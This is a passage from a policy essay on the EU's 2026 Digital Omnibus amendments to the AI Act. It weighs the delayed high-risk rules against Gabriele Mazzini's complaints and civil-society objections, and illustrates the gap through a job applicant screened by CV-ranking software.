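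Two changes affect rules that already applied. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to produce such material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing it. Legislators also softened the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level of it.

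Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act still covers other products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, but the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify requirements it can limit for them because sector law already gives equivalent protection. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release, calls the instruments implementing acts, but the regulation provides for delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

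### Whether a pause repairs the law

Erixon, who had objected that a pause improves nothing, also doubted that changing the AI Act alone would have much economic effect, because the GDPR, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act restrict AI companies too. He called for a review of all these laws together. In The Regulatory Review, the law professor Thibault Schrepel proposed writing triggers for revision into the Act, such as a set number of reported incidents or a set compliance cost for small companies. These triggers need evidence, much of which will exist only once companies have to comply. A pause therefore postpones the evidence that Schrepel wants to collect and that Draghi wanted before going ahead.

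Vera Lúcia Raposo assesses the finished text in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She counts seventeen months of delay for Annex III systems, but the official dates are sixteen months apart. Her best example is that a standard that has to cover healthcare, policing and education may work for one of them and mean little for another, and extra months will not make it more specific. She also doubts that there will be enough assessment bodies qualified under several laws.

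Her warning that companies may still be waiting for standards when the new date arrives is less convincing. More standards are due in 2027. They could be delayed again, so the extra time may not be enough, but it does address this particular problem.

In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE answered the general objection by arguing that a pause makes real simplification possible, provided that legislators pass the postponement first and on its own. EU laws took around 20 months on average to negotiate in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, but legislators had less than nine months for the Omnibus. The association warned that tying substantive reform to such an urgent deadline would make Parliament and the Council choose speed over quality.

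Legislators kept the package together, so nobody has tested DIGITALEUROPE's plan. Its warning was partly right, since the final changes are modest, but negotiators did find time to move machinery to sector law, as the association had wanted. The plan also depends on legislators returning to the harder questions once the deadline has moved, and they might equally lose interest. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at an IAPP event in 2025 that a delay was acceptable but that a long one could deprive the law of the momentum it needs.

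### Mazzini's complaints and the adopted text

The comparison here sets the final law beside what Mazzini said in 2025 and is not his verdict.

The amendment deals most directly with his complaint about the term "safety component". Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift should now fall outside the definition, provided that a fault in it cannot hurt passengers. Legislators did not change the definition of "substantial modification", the other term he had found unclear.

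Mazzini had also wanted a more sector-by-sector approach, and the machinery change moves in that direction. But the amendment does not change the Annex III list, so the same general requirements will still apply to hiring, education and credit scoring. Nobody has written separate rules for recruitment software, for example.

The amendment expands the Act's existing help for small firms. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may now use simplified quality management, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Companies somewhat above the small-business threshold may now use the simplified technical documentation. The amendment does not include the exemptions from certain duties that Mazzini had requested for companies below a set turnover.

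The Digital Omnibus barely changes the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which Mazzini blamed on the rush after ChatGPT. In November 2025, CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, complained that the proposal did not raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and the adopted law does not raise it either.

The amendment also does not reduce the follow-up work that Mazzini counted in Zurich. It removes some of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, including the power to prescribe a template for monitoring AI systems after they are sold. But it creates three new powers to adopt delegated acts and requires two more sets of guidelines, one on overlaps with product law by August 2027 and one on monitoring by September 2027. A new count would probably be higher than his 70.

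His September demand to "undo what already applies" went almost entirely unmet. The duty on AI literacy is now softer, but the rules for general-purpose models still apply, and the list of prohibited practices has grown since the interview.

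## The civil-society case against delay, and where it parts from Mazzini

Digital-rights, consumer and human-rights groups opposed both a limited postponement and the retreat Mazzini suggested in September 2025. They already thought some of the Act's safeguards were too weak, and did not want to lose any before the rules had started to apply. Their remedy for missing standards and guidance was to produce the guidance, fund the authorities and keep the dates.

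### Arguments against any postponement

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, the consumer organisation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi) drafted the main letter of 2025, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). In all, 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics, signed it. They sent it to three commissioners on 9 July, five days after a Commission spokesperson ruled out a pause.

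EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) says that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. It also cites the first "omnibus" of 2025, on corporate sustainability, as a warning of what happens when the Commission reopens a law. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe had made the same comparison a month earlier in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* (2025). She wrote that a plan to reduce overlapping duties had ended by stripping the sustainability laws of their core purpose.

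The July letter blames the late standards mainly on industry and calls industry's request for a pause "especially regrettable" for that reason. The signatories cite research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on companies' influence over the drafting. But companies can influence drafting without delaying it, and a company that dominates a committee may want to finish quickly on its own terms. The committee's secretariat gave other reasons for the delay, and the letter offers little to contradict them.

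On 23 September, 31 organisations wrote again, because almost no member state had passed its implementing law and named its authorities on time. EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025) asks the Commission to use its oversight powers against the states that were late. According to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*, the groups thought the Commission's passivity was making governments more hesitant. The full text, epicenter.works' *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, warns that without national laws and authorities nobody can effectively prevent or address harms under the Act. That is a good reason to press governments, but it also means keeping the August 2026 date would have achieved less than the campaigners hoped in countries with no authority to enforce the Act.

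Later letters focused on procedure. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal in November 2025, Amnesty International's *Joint statement* demanded an immediate halt to any reopening of the AI Act or the GDPR. In April 2026, 40 groups asked Parliament and the Council to reject the Omnibus outright. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and held no adequate public consultation.

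Niestadt confirms that the Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Commission did estimate that moving the high-risk dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. In an impact assessment, it could have weighed that saving against what job applicants, borrowers and pupils lose by waiting. Small firms were divided in the consultations. Those that answered the Commission's call for evidence wanted support tools and guidance more than legal changes, but the association SMEunited wanted the dates tied to the standards.

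After the May 2026 agreement, EDRi and eight partners also warned, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), that implementation is turning into "a de facto second legislative arena", where companies can attack rules they failed to stop during the negotiations. If complaints about readiness win one postponement, companies have less reason to prepare for the next deadline. Those that had already paid to be ready for August 2026 also lose out to competitors that waited.

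Two people close to the law and its standards also opposed a long pause, though neither speaks for civil society. Kai Zenner advises Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament. Sebastian Hallensleben works for the company Resaro and chairs JTC 21, the committee responsible for the late standards. In *Don't abandon our values*, they argued that a long suspension would confirm the EU's reputation for drafting laws well and enforcing them badly. They preferred a single official package of guidance, checklists and financial incentives for small firms, and suggested a central agency to enforce the EU's digital laws.

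But they also wrote that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk rules "might even be imperative". That puts them closer to the governments that wanted a limited delay than to the groups behind the July letter, although legislators adopted a longer delay of sixteen months. Hallensleben knew better than most how far the drafts had got. He also stood to benefit from a delay, since extra time for companies would take pressure off his committee.

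### A job applicant in the sixteen-month gap

Suppose a woman applies for a job in March 2027 at a private company that ranks CVs with software first sold in October 2026. Under the original timetable, the seller would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. The EU's amending regulation delays those requirements, and the related duties of sellers and users, until 2 December 2027 for hiring software.

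Until then, the Act does not require the seller to examine its training data for bias, manage the tool's risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging or design the tool so that a person can supervise it. It also does not require the employer to assign a competent person to oversee the ranking, or to tell the applicant that a high-risk system is helping to assess her.

It is unclear whether she can demand an explanation. Article 86 entitles people to ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Legislators did not postpone that article, but they did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover any hiring tool before December 2027.

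Parts of the Act already protect her. The employer may not use AI to infer her emotions in a video interview, because the Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment. If a chatbot interviews her, its provider must make sure she knows it is a machine. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that the deferral does not cover this duty. The duty does not help her with CV-ranking software that she never sees.

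The GDPR also still applies, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows. She can ask the employer for the personal data it holds about her. With some exceptions, she also has a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice read that right broadly in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The right probably doesn't apply if a recruiter treats the ranking as one consideration among several.

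Equality law forbids employers to discriminate by sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, whether a person or a program sorts the applications. Once a rejected applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But those facts are hard for her to get, because she sees only her own rejection, and a bias against women would show up only across many applicants' results, which the employer and perhaps the program's seller hold.

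A national equality body might investigate for her. The amended Article 77 lets such bodies go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. But the seller does not yet have to write most of those documents, so there may be little to obtain. Equality bodies keep whatever direct powers they have under other laws. The seller may already use ethnicity data to run a test that could help this applicant, but before December 2027 the Act does not require it to.

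The delay accounts for only part of the gap. The original Act already exempted systems that first went on sale before 2 August 2026. If the employer had bought software that first went on sale in 2025, the applicant could have lacked the same protections even without the delay. By postponing the cut-off sixteen months (EDRi counts fifteen), legislators extended the exemption to every tool first sold during that period.

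For those tools, the gap may continue after December 2027. The exemption covers a system's "operators", which under the Act include the employer as well as the seller. A woman who applies to the same company in 2029 could face the same software, with neither the seller nor the employer bound by the high-risk duties.

EDRi calls this a counter-productive incentive to put systems on the market before the deadline. The strength of the incentive depends on what counts as a significant change. The recital first says that the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", then that a significant change ends it. Many hiring tools will lose the exemption fairly soon if retraining a model on new data counts as significant, but could keep it for years if it doesn't. The exemption may also discourage sellers from fixing their tools, because redesigning a tool to remove a bias could bring the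 seller under the full rules.

Credit and insurance raise similar problems. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that a biased model could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, and that an insurer could raise a customer's premium because of predicted health, all without the person's knowledge or consent, as Armangau reported. He was criticising the whole November 2025 package, which included a separate data protection bill, so the delay alone would not produce everything he described.

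The delay does postpone one safeguard for borrowers and for buyers of life and health insurance. Banks and insurers will have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them, a duty that most private employers will not have when they use AI to assess job applicants. Legislators kept this requirement but let companies reuse parts of their data-protection assessments to meet it. EDRi fears that companies will treat the two assessments as the same, although a data-protection assessment often concentrates on security. A bank could hold its data lawfully and securely and still use a model that scores people from one district too low.

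### Points of disagreement with Mazzini

A search found no direct exchange between Mazzini and these opponents of delay. EDRi's analysis of the Omnibus does not name him, and he does not respond to the letters in any of his 2025 statements discussed here. The comparison therefore relies on statements the two sides made at different times and for different audiences.

Mazzini and the campaigners share some complaints. Mazzini says in his August slides that the Act lacks needed legal clarity, and EDRi argues that timely guidance would have provided more certainty than a postponement. Both criticise the code of practice for general-purpose models, Mazzini because the law leaves essential details to it and the campaigners because companies had so much influence over it. EDRi also objects that the Omnibus makes the Act depend even more on future standards and guidance. Mazzini made a similar point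 by counting follow-up documents.

They differ on how much to ask of companies in the meantime. Mazzini feared that small firms without standards would struggle or drop products, and the Commission's figures partly support him. According to Niestadt, the impact assessment for the 2021 proposal put the maximum cost to companies at €10,000. The Commission has since said that several compliance costs could be higher than it first estimated.

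EDRi does not deny the difficulty, but blames the Commission for reopening the law instead of helping companies comply. This is persuasive as criticism of what the Commission did in 2025, but was less useful as advice in June 2026, when EDRi urged members of Parliament to reject the Omnibus. Rejection would have brought the requirements into effect that summer while the standards were still missing. Poland's idea of suspending fines would have softened the effect, but EDRi's analysis offers no comparable transitional measure.

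EDRi also rejects company size as a measure of risk. It objects to the Omnibus's lighter paperwork for firms with up to 750 employees because a firm of that size can build surveillance tools. Mazzini wanted to go further than the Omnibus and exempt small companies from some duties altogether. He accepted that small companies can cause harm, and EDRi accepts that they need practical help. The dispute is over which duties a small company may skip, and neither side has drawn up a list.

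The job applicant's case favours the opponents of delay on whether existing law protects people well enough. Mazzini's slides list many EU laws that apply to AI, but those most relevant to the applicant help her mainly after a rejection, and they give her little means of finding out that she has a claim. Lazaro Cabrera argues that people who point to overlaps between the Act and other laws overestimate what those laws do about problems specific to AI. She adds that the Act already explains how its data rules fit with the GDPR, and that guidelines can settle remaining conflicts without an amendment.

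Mazzini's list also included, in brackets, the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, which the Commission had dropped from its plans six months earlier. In the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gap this left and the case for a new attempt. Mazzini could still answer that a gap in the law on hiring should be filled by a rule specific to hiring.

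Testing hiring software for bias sets privacy against fairness. In the text that Spence wrote up, Mazzini complained that the Act's ban on inferring race from biometric data applies even when the purpose is to prevent discrimination. He overstated this somewhat, because the Act exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. EDRi has the opposite worry, that the Omnibus will make the use of sensitive data routine in AI development. Both concerns are reasonable, because nobody can tell whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group without some data on ethnicity, and applicants who fear discrimination have good reason to withhold it.

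The opponents' prediction that reopening the law would weaken it came partly true. Companies that consider a system exempt from the high-risk rules now file a shorter database entry, which omits their reasons for claiming the exemption and the countries where they sell the system. But campaigners helped save the registration duty itself. The duty to report serious incidents, which Lazaro Cabrera had feared would be cut as mere paperwork, also remains in the Act.

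Mazzini wanted much larger changes than the Omnibus, but it should worry him too, because legislators who reopened the Act to simplify it also added prohibitions and new follow-up work, as they had in the first negotiations. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* in The Regulatory Review, are uneasy about the certainty on both sides and regard revision as a normal part of regulating something new. But they want revision to follow from evidence, and the high-risk rules had not yet produced any. Their argument supports reviewing the rules after they have applied for a while more than it supports the Omnibus or a halt.

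The deepest disagreement is over having a general AI law. Mazzini came to prefer sector-by-sector rules, and Zenner shares that view but still opposes a long pause. Zenner called Britain's reliance on existing regulators "superior compared to the AI Act", according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act to lead to period of legal uncertainty*. In an interview for GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, he admitted that the EU had wanted to be first "with a flashy AI law", but maintained that its drafters had designed it to evolve.

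EDRi defends the general law because the risks do not fit neatly into sectors, and uses machinery as its example. AI in a factory machine can cause an injury, but it can also set the pace of work and monitor the operator. Machinery law covers the injury but was not written to address surveillance or bias. The requirements that the Commission must now add to machinery law address part of this problem. But the recital that lists what to carry over from the Act omits Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.
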